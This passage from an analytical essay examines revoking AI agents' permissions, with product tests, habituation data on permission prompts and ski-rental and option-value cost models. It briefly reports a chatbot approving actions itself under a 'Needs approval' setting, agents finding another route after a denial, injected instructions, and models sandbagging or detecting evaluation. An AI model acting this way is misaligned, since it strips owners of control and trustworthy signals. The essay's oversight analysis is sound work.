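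### What a revocation can miss

Suppose the programmer opens her assistant's settings and clicks "disconnect" next to GitHub. Depending on how the product works, several things may survive the click:

- The token may still be valid at GitHub. If she deletes it there, every copy stops working, but removing it from one tool leaves the copies in the others.
- A tool server may hold a credential of its own. Disconnecting the assistant from the server doesn't end the server's access to her account.
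- Sub-agents may have received separate tokens, which a cascade has to find.
- An old session may retain the permissions it had when she last used it.
- Requests may already be on their way.
- The assistant may remember what it has read.

A person can revoke only the access she knows about, and a stray token like the one at PocketOS is easy to miss. Binding a token to one machine or program helps with stray copies, because a thief then also needs the holder's identity. But in Dantuluri and Sundi's own tests, a stolen token worked as soon as the attacker could present the victim's identity.

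Requests already in flight are harder to stop. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has placed a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside provider. The owner cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees that the agent's process has ended. All three signs are accurate, but another program can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase, because nothing at that stage checks the token again.

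In MCP and A2A (a protocol agents use to communicate with each other), cancelling is a request to stop, so a confirmed cancellation does not establish that the underlying work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to check the grant where an action takes effect. When the owner revokes a grant, a central record first closes it so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could still act on the grant then installs a *fence*, a rule that refuses anything depending on the grant after that point. Each service also reports what it accepted before its fence went up and what it sent to or received from the other services. The system declares the grant finished only if all the reports have arrived and match. If anything is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the owner waits.

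In the tests, cancelling alone failed to stop a late action in both runs that tried it, and closing the central record without a fence failed in one run. Late actions were stopped in two runs with fences, one in which the system restarted, and one that involved an outdated process. These few runs, none with a real provider, illustrate the argument but don't measure how often late actions occur.

The fence also determines whether a late action is handled by revocation or recovery. A service refuses any purchase request that arrives after its fence goes up, but a purchase it accepted earlier stands, and somebody has to cancel or refund it. If a provider offers no fence, no expiry and no way to check what it has accepted, nobody can tell whether it accepted or refused the purchase.

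No comparable mechanism exists for revoking what the agent has learned. Discarding a session's context removes less than it used to, because many agents now keep notes from one session to the next. An agent can also infer information that its permission did not cover. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to see this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event is labeled "weekly", the agent can infer that it will happen next week too, and revoking its calendar access afterwards does not remove that knowledge.

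### What proposals and products offer

Research on agent permissions has mostly focused on how users grant them. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of the six, including IsolateGPT, allow this only between sessions, which is little help when an agent misbehaves during a long session. Two other systems learn rules from users' decisions but give users no way to reverse those rules.

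Sharma and Grossman's AC4A is one of the six. The user sees her agent's permissions on a dashboard and can remove any of them. Whenever the agent calls a service or uses a web page, the software checks whether its current permissions cover everything the action needs, and blocks the action if they don't. Because the software checks every action, a removal takes effect at the next one. But if the user removes "read October 2026" and the agent also holds "read all of 2026", it can still read October. As with C in the database example, the user has to find every grant that covers the access she wants to end.

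The common multi-agent frameworks leave revocation to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in way to propagate a revocation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, though they ran only LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They credit MCP's July 2026 authorisation specification with partial support because it builds on OAuth, but mark revocation as absent from it in their comparison of standards. The specification ties each token to one server but has no way to narrow a permission as one agent passes it to the next, a gap that Tomašev and colleagues had criticised in February.

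Commercial agents do better than the research systems at letting users revoke permissions. Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. For each agent with revocable permissions, they granted access to a test e-mail account or a folder, had the agent use it, and then revoked the access. They repeated the task to see whether the agent failed, and checked whether the menus showed the change. This is a sensible test of what a user would notice, but it would not detect a copied token or a queued request.

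Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did worst on revocation. A user who had allowed it to read or delete files in a folder could not revoke that permission within the session. New sessions started without the permission, but it was still in force when anyone reopened an old session from the app's history, contrary to the app's message. The only permanent remedies Michael and Roesner found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

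They found a less obvious problem in the Claude chatbot. A user can partially revoke a permission by changing it from "Always allow" to "Needs approval". Under the lower setting, Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating a draft e-mail, without asking the user. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser, so the user had no permission to withdraw. The agent could also open Gmail in that browser, whereas the chat mode needed permission to access Gmail, so disconnecting Gmail from the chat may not stop the agent from opening it.

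These are unlikely to be isolated faults. Zhang and Wang examined 18 commercial web agents for a study they presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, Zhang and Wang found missing or deceptive revocation options, overly coarse permissions, and access that was broader than what users had chosen on the screen.

Some of this may already be out of date, since Michael and Roesner warn that such products change quickly. They told Anthropic about the chatbot's behaviour on 2 July 2026. They reproduced it at least three times in June and July, but they report no test of Cowork's folder access after the original walkthrough.

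A user who wants to be sure access has ended can withdraw it at the service that holds the resource, such as in the security settings of her GitHub or Google account. The service decides whether to accept the agent's requests, whatever the agent's own menus show. For a folder on her own computer, the operating system makes that decision, which is why its controls worked on Cowork when the app offered none.

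## The costs of granting, holding and revoking

Suppose the programmer's assistant has just fixed the build and still holds a token with write access. If she deletes the token now, she will have to create another the next time the build breaks. If she leaves it in place, she avoids that work, but the assistant can change her code while it reads issues that strangers have posted. The better choice depends on how much work it takes to grant and revoke the permission, and how risky it is to let the assistant hold it.

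### What the costs consist of

*Grant cost* (G) is the attention, delay and effort of giving a permission once. The programmer has to stop working, understand the assistant's request, and find the right setting. If an administrator has to approve the token, the programmer and the assistant both wait. One prompt may take a second to answer and another ten minutes, so the number of prompts alone is a poor measure of G. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which compares several ways of granting permissions, also measures the total time people spend intervening.

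*Revocation cost* (R) is the effort of noticing the need for a withdrawal, deciding on it and carrying it out, plus the disruption it causes. Deleting the token is usually the easy part, but first the programmer has to remember it exists and work out whether anything still depends on it. If she pasted it into three tools, deleting it breaks all three.

*Holding cost* (h) is the expected harm, per unit of time, from the agent having the permission. It is roughly how often something goes wrong multiplied by the average loss each time. Things can go wrong because the agent makes a mistake, follows an injected instruction, or leaks its credential to a thief, so a permission has a holding cost even while the agent isn't using it. The loss includes the cost of recovery and any damage that recovery can't repair, so a good backup lowers h without changing the permission.

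The cost of holding a permission also depends on what else the agent holds. Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent by the minute for authority above its baseline, with a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The charge also depends on how many of three properties the session has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change or send things outside. It is multiplied by 1.5 if the session has one of these and by 3 if it has two, and the software refuses any permission that would add the third. A permission that adds a second property therefore doubles the charge for everything the agent already holds above its baseline.

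In one example of a build repair, an agent that reads the code first and then holds write access for six minutes is charged 93 units. If it had held read and write access together for 20 minutes, the charge would have been 240. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much of the holding cost an agent can avoid by asking for access late and giving it up early.

The user usually bears G and most of R, while other people may bear h. In the PocketOS case, the rental businesses that lost their bookings for a weekend had not granted the agent any permissions.

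### Keep or revoke

The model below is new and deliberately simple. Its mathematics comes from work on computers that power down when idle. The model measures all three costs in one unit, such as ten minutes of work, and assumes for now that the programmer bears all of them.

Let $T$ be the time until the assistant next needs the permission. Keeping the permission until then costs $hT$. Revoking it costs $R$ now and $G$ when the need returns. So keeping it is cheaper if

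$$hT < G + R.$$

The programmer doesn't know $T$, but she may know how often the need comes up. If needs arrive at random at an average rate $r$, the average wait is $1/r$, and keeping the permission is cheaper on average when

$$\frac{h}{r} < G + R.$$

Suppose h is 2 units a day, G is 3 and R is 5. She should then keep the permission if the assistant needs it more often than once every four days on average, and otherwise revoke it after each use.

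If needs really do arrive at random at a known rate, there is no point in waiting a few days to see what happens. After three idle days, the expected remaining wait is as long as it was at the start, so she has learned nothing. Revoking after an idle time $t$ costs on average

$$(1 - e^{-rt})\,\frac{h}{r} + e^{-rt}\,(G + R),$$

which is a weighted average of the cost of always keeping the permission and the cost of revoking it at once. It can never be lower than the cheaper of these.

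An agent tends to need a permission in bursts. It may write to a repository five times during a repair and then not again for months. A long gap in use is evidence that the job is over, so it makes sense to revoke a permission that has gone unused for a while.

### How long to wait

A reasonable idle limit is the time at which the accumulated holding cost equals the cost of revoking the permission and granting it again:

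$$\tau = \frac{G + R}{h}.$$

With the numbers above, the limit is 8/2, or four days. The programmer can use it without predicting anything, and it never costs her more than twice what perfect foresight would, provided the need eventually returns.

We can prove this by comparing her with somebody who knows $T$ in advance. That person's cost would be the smaller of $hT$ and $G + R$.

1. If the need returns within the limit ($T \leq \tau$), the programmer has kept the permission and pays $hT$. This is no more than $G + R$, so foresight would have cost the same.
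2. If the need returns after the limit ($T > \tau$), she has paid $h\tau = G + R$ for holding the permission, and pays another $G + R$ to revoke it and grant it again. The total is $2(G + R)$, while foresight would have cost $G + R$.

Since she pays at most twice the minimum in each gap between uses, she also pays at most twice the minimum overall.

If the need never returns, someone with foresight would revoke the permission immediately, at a cost of only $R$. The programmer's cost is $G + R$ for holding it plus $R$ for revoking it, which in the example makes 13 units against 5. Her total cost is therefore guaranteed to be at most twice the total with foresight, plus at most one extra $G$ per permission. This exception matters because one-off tasks are common for agents. If she knows that a task is finished for good, she should revoke the permission without waiting for the limit.

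Computer scientists know this as the *ski-rental problem*. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski must decide each day whether to rent skis again or buy a pair. Renting corresponds to holding the permission for another day, and buying to incurring $G + R$. *Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2021) explains that a processor with one sleep state presents essentially the same problem, because it uses power while awake and idle, but waking it up again also takes energy. *Simple and Effective Dynamic Provisioning for Power-Proportional Data Centers* (2011) applies the rule to servers. A server that runs out of work stays on for a fixed time and switches off if no new job arrives.

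*Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* (Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, 1990) studies a program waiting for another to release a lock. The program can keep checking the lock, which wastes processor time, or let something else run and incur a fixed cost to resume later. The simple rule is to keep checking until the time spent equals the cost of resuming. The paper also states that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than twice the cost achievable with foresight. For permissions, this is because a permission may be needed again just after the programmer revokes it. If she waited for a time $t$ before revoking, her total cost is then $ht + G + R$, while with foresight it would have been the smaller of $ht$ and $G + R$. The ratio is at least two, and equals two only when $ht = G + R$.

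Choosing the limit at random lowers the expected cost to about 1.58 times the cost with perfect foresight, as long as the needs don't depend on the choice. In the example, software would pick a limit between zero and four days, with later times more likely. The saving is probably not worth the confusion of permissions disappearing at unpredictable times.

Looking at past use seems more practical. One rule depends only on the previous wait. If that wait was shorter than the limit, the programmer again keeps the permission for up to the full limit before revoking it. If it was longer, she revokes the permission immediately after the next use. This never costs more than about three times the cost with foresight, because after a long wait even someone with foresight has already incurred $G + R$.

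Antoniadis and colleagues add a prediction of how long each idle period will last. If the predictions are accurate, the total cost is little more than it would be if those lengths were known in advance. If they are poor, it is not much more than 1.58 times that, plus a fixed amount. An agent with a list of upcoming tasks could supply the predictions, but it could supply false ones if it is following an injected instruction, so it helps that the method limits how much a bad prediction can add to the cost.

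The programmer can also remove permissions in steps, much as some processors have several sleep states. Suppose that read-only access has a holding cost of 0.5 a day, that removing and restoring write access costs 3 in total, and that removing and restoring everything costs 8. The programmer should drop write access after two idle days and the rest after ten. Antoniadis and colleagues note that the factor of two still holds with several states.

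### Why harder grants lead to hoarding

The idle limit depends on how hard it is to grant and revoke a permission as well as on how dangerous the permission is.

| Situation | G | R | h per day | Idle limit | Holding cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 days | 8 |
| Automatic expiry makes revocation free | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 days | 3 |
| Grants become harder to get | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 days | 14 |

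Automatic expiry cuts the limit from four days to one and a half because nobody has to notice the permission or decide what to do with it. (R may not fall all the way to zero, since a permission that expires halfway through a job still causes disruption.)

Raising G has the opposite effect. Suppose a company worried about agents with too much access adds a form and a second approver, raising G from 3 to 9. The programmer now has good reason to keep an unused permission for seven days. By then, the expected harm has reached 14 units, compared with 8 at the old limit. In general, the holding cost at the limit equals $G + R$, whatever h is, so each extra unit of effort in getting a permission makes it worth accepting one more unit of expected harm before giving the permission up.

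Making permissions harder to grant also encourages people to ask for them in bundles. If a repair needs three permissions, asking for them separately costs 3G, while asking for them together costs G. With G at 3, the bundle saves 6 units, enough to cover the cost of holding one unneeded permission for three days. With G at 9, it saves 18 units, enough for nine days. The user may then ask for a few more permissions in case the next task needs them.

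People can end up with surplus permissions without being careless or deliberately weighing the trade-offs. Those who have waited two days for an administrator's approval are understandably reluctant to give up the permissions they got, and next time they will ask for more. A later section covers other causes of surplus permissions.

Making grants harder can still be worthwhile if it leads to real scrutiny. A second approver who reads each request and rejects the bad ones prevents harm that an idle limit would not. If the approver accepts everything, raising G only leads to longer holding and larger bundles. Permission prompts have the same problem on a smaller scale, and there is much more evidence about them.

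### What a prompt buys

For a long time, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The newest figure, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users aren't paying attention. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 of them. How often users refuse the dangerous requests is a better measure of their attention.

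Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells an automatic alternative to these prompts, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Even so, the rates are so low that real users would have to do several times better to be reliable.

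The decline in attention within a session looks like *habituation*, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times and seen nothing bad happen stops reading the prompt, often without deciding to. Attention recovers somewhat after a break.

Long before AI agents existed, research found that people paid little attention to phone permissions. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed all the permissions an app requested before installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. In both studies, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that the permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents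 could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority might protect others by mentioning bad permissions in reviews. This is less likely to work for an agent's prompts, because usually only one person sees each prompt.

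The value of a prompt can be written in the same terms as the other costs. Suppose a share $p$ of requests is dangerous, the user catches a dangerous request with probability $c$, and each one she catches saves a loss $L$. If answering costs her $a$ in attention, the prompt is worth showing only if

$$p\,c\,L > a.$$

If, for illustration, one request in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, then prompting a user who catches 17% of dangerous requests saves more time than it takes when the average loss exceeds about eight hours of work. If she catches 5%, the loss has to exceed about 28 hours. A prompt about formatting a file will never meet this standard, but a prompt about deleting a live database might, even with a tired user.

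Each prompt, even a harmless one, takes five seconds to answer and also lowers $c$ for the prompts that follow. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent, one that asks a human to review five actions a day and one that asks for five hundred. The second guard nominally provides more oversight but leads to a worse outcome, because the reviewer starts approving everything.

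Some prompts would get little scrutiny even from a fresh and attentive user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a user can read the whole command and still not know what she is approving.

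That study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had acted on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information. Reports of problems can't show how often prompts worked, but they suggest that bad prompts also do harm indirectly, by leading people to turn prompts off.

Refusing a request may also achieve less than the user expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another way to reach their goal after a user denies a request. If the agent may not run one command but can get the same result with another, the prompt has taken up the user's attention without preventing anything. The study also warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

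Developers may also supervise an agent in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) finds that developers who watch an agent's output, and interrupt it when necessary, review its approval requests less closely. This may be sensible if they notice problems in time.

People respond to what a prompt contains when they can understand it. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes an experiment with a simulated assistant that asked to share personal data. About 95% of participants chose automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared data that the task did not need in at least some scenarios. But 56% chose automatic sharing for entertainment tasks and only 22% for financial ones. When the assistant asked for clearly irrelevant data, the share choosing "always" fell from about 83% to 74%. Similarly, Claude Code's users reject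 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect a preference for a different plan rather than a concern about danger, but they show that users read the plans.

Many users avoid the prompts by granting broader permissions. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The model predicts this kind of bundling, since writing one broad rule takes less effort than answering hundreds of prompts.

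Anthropic responded by letting software do most of the reviewing. In its auto mode, a second model checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the test with paid professionals. In an earlier, harder test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

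A lightweight automatic check that is good enough for a given action greatly lowers G and gives people less reason to hoard permissions. With G at 0.1 and R at zero, the idle limit in the example falls to 72 minutes. But permissions that people have already hoarded remain until someone removes them. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while running but leaves them in the user's settings, and they apply again as soon as she switches to another mode.

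### Where the model fails

The rule needs a value for h, and nobody has good data on how often agents misuse a particular permission. Suppose the programmer believes that h is 2 a day and sets a limit of four days, but the true figure is 20. If the need returns just after she revokes the permission, holding it has cost 80 and revoking and regranting it costs 8, for a total of 88, compared with 8 with foresight. If the true figure is 0.2, the same sequence costs 8.8, compared with 0.8 with foresight. Both totals are 11 times the minimum. In general, if her estimate is wrong by a factor of $k$, the guarantee weakens from twice the cost of foresight to $k + 1$ times.

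Parkinson and colleagues describe their charges as administrative weights for comparing actions, not as estimates of loss or of the probability of an attack. This is probably the best anyone can do at present. Judging that write access is more dangerous than read access is easier than putting a figure on either, and an organisation can use that judgment to give write access a shorter limit without knowing exactly how short it should be. The judgment should also change as the owner learns how reliable the agent is.

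Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. A holding cost of 2 a day could mean a small nuisance every day or a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of losing 2,000 units, about eight weeks of work. The rule gives both permissions a limit of four days. A large company with many agents may be able to treat them alike because its losses average out over time, but a small firm may not survive the disaster, whatever it saved on the quiet days. The firm won't quickly learn this from experience, either. If an agent holds the dangerous permission all year, there is still about a 69% chance that nothing goes wrong, and the firm may conclude that the permission was safe.

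Neither a short idle limit nor the cap that Parkinson and colleagues put on an agent's total charges stops harm that takes only seconds. For permissions whose misuse nobody can undo, they recommend either a ban or approval for every use. Asking for approval is worthwhile only if the user actually reads the request, which is a reason to limit other prompts.

Another assumption so far is that the programmer bears all three costs. If she bears G and R in full but only a quarter of the harm, her share of the holding cost is 0.5 a day. Following the rule, she would then set an idle limit of 8/0.5, or 16 days, although four would be right for everyone together. Her employer could set the limit instead, using its best estimate of the full value of h. But if most of the harm would fall on customers, the employer's limit may also be too long, unless contracts or the law make it pay for their losses.

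## Deciding when the agent's reliability is unknown

With an idle limit, the programmer can decide how long to keep a permission that her assistant has been using. The decision is harder when she connects a new agent and doesn't know whether it is reliable. If she can revoke the permission later, she can reasonably try the agent. How much risk she can take depends on how much effort or disruption revoking would involve and how soon she would notice that an agent is unreliable.

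### When to leave things as they are

Let $V$ be the expected future value of the agent having the permission rather than not having it, after subtracting the holding cost. If the agent doesn't have the permission, granting it costs $G$, so the owner should grant it only if $V > G$. If the agent already has it, revoking it costs $R$, so she should revoke it only if $V < -R$. If $V$ is between $-R$ and $G$, she should leave things as they are.

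Suppose G is 3 and R is 5, as before, and $V$ is $-2$. The permission does slightly more harm than good, so the owner would not grant it today. But if the agent already holds it, she would leave it in place, because revoking it would mean giving up 5 to avoid a loss of 2. Two agents with equally useful permissions can therefore end up with different access only because one was granted the permission at a better time.

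In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) found the same pattern for a firm that pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm should enter only when the price is above one level and leave only when it is below a lower one. Between those levels, it should stay as it is, whether active or idle. Dixit calls this *hysteresis*, meaning that the present state depends on past conditions as well as current ones.

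The gap between the thresholds for granting and revoking is wider than the two costs alone would justify. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 0.9 of the same benefit now, so a steady gain of 0.3 a period is worth 3 in total and just repays a grant cost of 3. If the gain might soon vanish, the owner should require more than 0.3 a period before granting the permission. She should also accept a somewhat larger loss before revoking it, since the permission may become useful again and she would then incur the grant cost a second time. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when the costs of entering and leaving a market were small. It may explain why firms stay in business through long periods of operating losses, as Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis*.

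The comparison with firms makes permissions look a little better than they are. A firm can see its losses in its accounts, but the expected harm from a permission isn't visible until something goes wrong. The owner may believe that $V$ is $-2$ when it is really $-20$. Inaction is sensible only if her estimate is roughly right, which is a good reason to reduce $R$. If $R$ were zero, she could withdraw any permission as soon as it seemed to do more harm than good.

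### Waiting for information

The rule works only if $V$ accounts for what the owner could do later. Suppose a permission is worth 0.4 a period now, and next period the programmer will find out whether her company is going ahead with a project. From then on, the permission will be worth 0.9 a period if the project goes ahead and −0.1 if it doesn't. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

If she grants the permission now, its expected value is

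$$0.4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(9 - 1) = 4,$$

because 0.9 a period for ever is worth 9, and a loss of 0.1 a period for ever comes to 1. (She would not pay 5 to revoke a permission that costs her 1.) After paying G, she gains 1. If she waits and grants it only when the project goes ahead, she gains $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(9 - 3) = 2.7$. Waiting is better, although granting the permission now would also more than pay for itself. By the definition above, $V$ is $4 - 2.7 = 1.3$, which is less than G.

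Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea of *quasi-option value*, the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known, for decisions about developing wild land. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government can preserve or turn into farmland. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, preserving it is worth 320 in total, against 140 for clearing it then. If the forest proves less valuable, preserving it is worth 60, and the government can still choose to clear it, which is worth 140. Clearing the forest at the start would have ruled out the 320.

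In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show that someone who ignores the chance to learn always understates the advantage of preserving the land. Immediate development can still be the right choice if its benefits are large enough to justify an irreversible step. They also warn against adding quasi-option value as a separate benefit at the end, because a calculation that allows for later decisions, like the programmer's, already includes it.

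An irrevocable grant is like clearing the forest. If the owner can easily revoke the grant, and can undo or tolerate what the agent has already done, she commits herself to little more than G. She therefore gains less by waiting, though in the programmer's case a grant cost of 3 was enough by itself to make waiting worthwhile.

Waiting can also do damage. The OECD gives the example of a government that delays spending on climate policy until the science improves, which may allow irreversible warming in the meantime. An owner who spends months deciding whether an agent may install security updates faces a smaller version of this problem.

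In practice, a rough but honest estimate of the benefits and harms probably matters more than the option value. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but made much less difference than valuing the forest properly.

In all these cases, information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases where people can learn only by acting. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. This strengthens the case for some drilling, and the question is how little is enough. They thought most environmental questions could be studied without acting, since biologists can study a forest without clearing any of it.

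A programmer can learn something about an agent's reliability before giving it real access, by reading about other people's experience or running it on a copy of her repository. But a copy has no colleagues editing the same files and no customers who might reply, so she may have to give the agent real access to learn how it handles them.

### A trial grant

This example is new, and its numbers are invented. A reliable agent is worth 1 a period to its owner, and a bad one is worth −5. She can't tell them apart in advance, but one period of use reveals which kind she has. The discount factor is 0.9 and G is 1. How confident does she have to be that the agent is reliable before she grants the permission?

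Call her confidence $p$. If the agent is reliable, she keeps it, and it is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10.$$

If it is bad, she loses 5 in the first period and then pays R to revoke the permission at the start of the second, which is worth $0.9R$ today. She should try the agent if

$$10p - (1 - p)(5 + 0.9R) - 1 \geq 0,$$

which gives

$$p \geq \frac{6 + 0.9R}{15 + 0.9R}.$$

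- If revocation is free, she needs a confidence of $6/15 = 0.40$.
- If revocation costs 10, she needs $15/24 = 0.625$.
- If revocation is impossible, a bad agent costs her 5 in every period, or 50 in total. The condition becomes $10p - 50(1 - p) - 1 \geq 0$, and she needs $51/60 = 0.85$.

At a confidence of 0.40, she expects to revoke the permission three times out of five. The trial is still worth running because she gains 9 if the agent is reliable and loses 6 if it is unreliable, both net of the grant cost.

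An owner can be stuck with a permission even when she is able to revoke it. A known bad agent has a $V$ of $-50$, so she will revoke its permission only if R, the loss from revoking it, is below 50. At exactly 50, the formula also gives 0.85. If R is higher, the permission is effectively permanent, even if the settings page has a button for withdrawing it.

Free revocation is worth most to an owner who is fairly confident, but not quite confident enough to make a permanent grant. At $p = 0.85$, a permanent grant gains her nothing on average, while a revocable one gains her 6.75. At $p = 0.40$ she gains nothing either way, and if she is certain the agent is reliable, she has no use for revocation.

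### Learning from a clean record

The example rests on the optimistic assumption that a single period fully reveals the agent's reliability. Suppose a bad agent usually neither helps nor harms, but has a one-in-ten chance each period of causing a loss of 50. The average loss is still 5 a period. The owner revokes the permission after the first failure, but that failure may take many periods to occur, and she loses 50 when it does.

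With free revocation, a bad agent now costs her on average

$$5 \times (1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{0.19} \approx 26.3,$$

where 0.81 is the 0.9 chance that the agent hasn't failed yet times the discount factor. Putting this in place of the earlier 5 raises the required confidence from 0.40 to about 0.75.

| Cost of revoking | Confidence needed if one period reveals a bad agent | Confidence needed if a bad agent fails one period in ten |
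|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| Revocation impossible | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When failures are rare, reducing the penalty for revoking permission from 10 to 0 lowers the threshold for granting it only from 0.78 to 0.75. A lower penalty helps mainly if the owner can tell when to revoke.

If the agent completes 300 trial runs without a failure, and each run is independent of the others, she can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. An agent that failed in 1% of runs would have a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, chance of completing all 300 without a failure. To rule out rates above 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 clean runs.

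Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failure does 500 times as much harm as a normal run does good, the agent is worth having only if it fails less than once in 500 runs. To establish that, she would need about 1,500 clean runs, not 300. A coding agent might make that many small edits fairly quickly, but an agent that prepares a company's monthly accounts would need more than a century.

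The owner's starting opinion matters too. Suppose she is 40% confident that an agent never fails, and thinks that otherwise it fails in one run out of a hundred. After 300 clean runs, she should be about 93% confident that it never fails. But if she had assumed a failure rate of one run out of a thousand instead, the same record should raise her confidence to only 47%.

These calculations assume that the trial resembles the work to come. Three hundred summaries of similar bug reports may amount to little more than one test repeated 300 times. Later tasks may involve other repositories, other tools or hostile text, and the provider may replace the model. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for particular skills, issued by those who have seen the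 agent use them. An owner can do much the same by recording which tasks the agent did well, as well as how often it succeeded.

A worse possibility is that the agent behaves well only while little is at stake. A later section considers whether an agent would have a reason to do this, but Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed on a test. If a bad agent passes a trial as reliably as a good one, passing shouldn't change the owner's confidence. The trial may even leave her worse off if she grants more because the agent passed.

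Tomašev and colleagues describe graduated authority, in which new agents face limits on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little interference. This is sensible if failures come from incompetence, which tends to show up in small tasks as well as large ones. It protects much less against an agent that behaves differently once the limits are gone. The owner can reduce that risk by raising the limits in small steps, since a good record with refunds of up to £50 is decent evidence about refunds of £60 but poor evidence about refunds of £5,000. Continuing to check a random share of the work at every level also helps.

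### How people decide

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that Help Net Security reported on, in which people made such decisions about a simulated assistant. The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and excluded two for invalid answers. Participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. Each answered five questions about which tools and data the assistant should use, and 20 about whether it could share particular data with a tool. They could choose "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that occasion and have the assistant ask again next time.

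In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Wu and colleagues treat these requests as the agent's mistakes. In this comparison, the share of participants who chose "always" at least once fell from about 83% to 74%, as noted earlier, and the share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68% to about 79%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that people become less willing to grant permissions when an agent makes mistakes. The rise in participants who never chose "always" is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the comparison sets 15 ordinary questions against five with mistakes, participants had fewer chances to choose "always" in the second group, so more of them would have avoided it anyway. The rise in participants who refused at least once is more convincing, because fewer questions should have produced fewer of them. But the study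 compares responses to good and bad requests, and doesn't test whether people withdraw existing permissions after a mistake.

People also had trouble recognising the mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that unnecessary data was needed, they shared it 78.2% of the time. If an owner can't recognise a failure during a trial, she can't learn from it, even if she has planned carefully for revoking the permission.

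On average, participants chose "always" in 33.8% of decisions and "never" in 10.7%. In the remaining decisions, more than half, they preferred to keep the option open and have the assistant check with them again. That is reasonable for data as sensitive as a passport, but it also brings back prompts so constant that people stopped reading them.

Wu and colleagues therefore tried to predict participants' decisions with a language model. They gave it each participant's background and earlier decisions, along with suggestions based on what similar participants had chosen. The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its high-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of the requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

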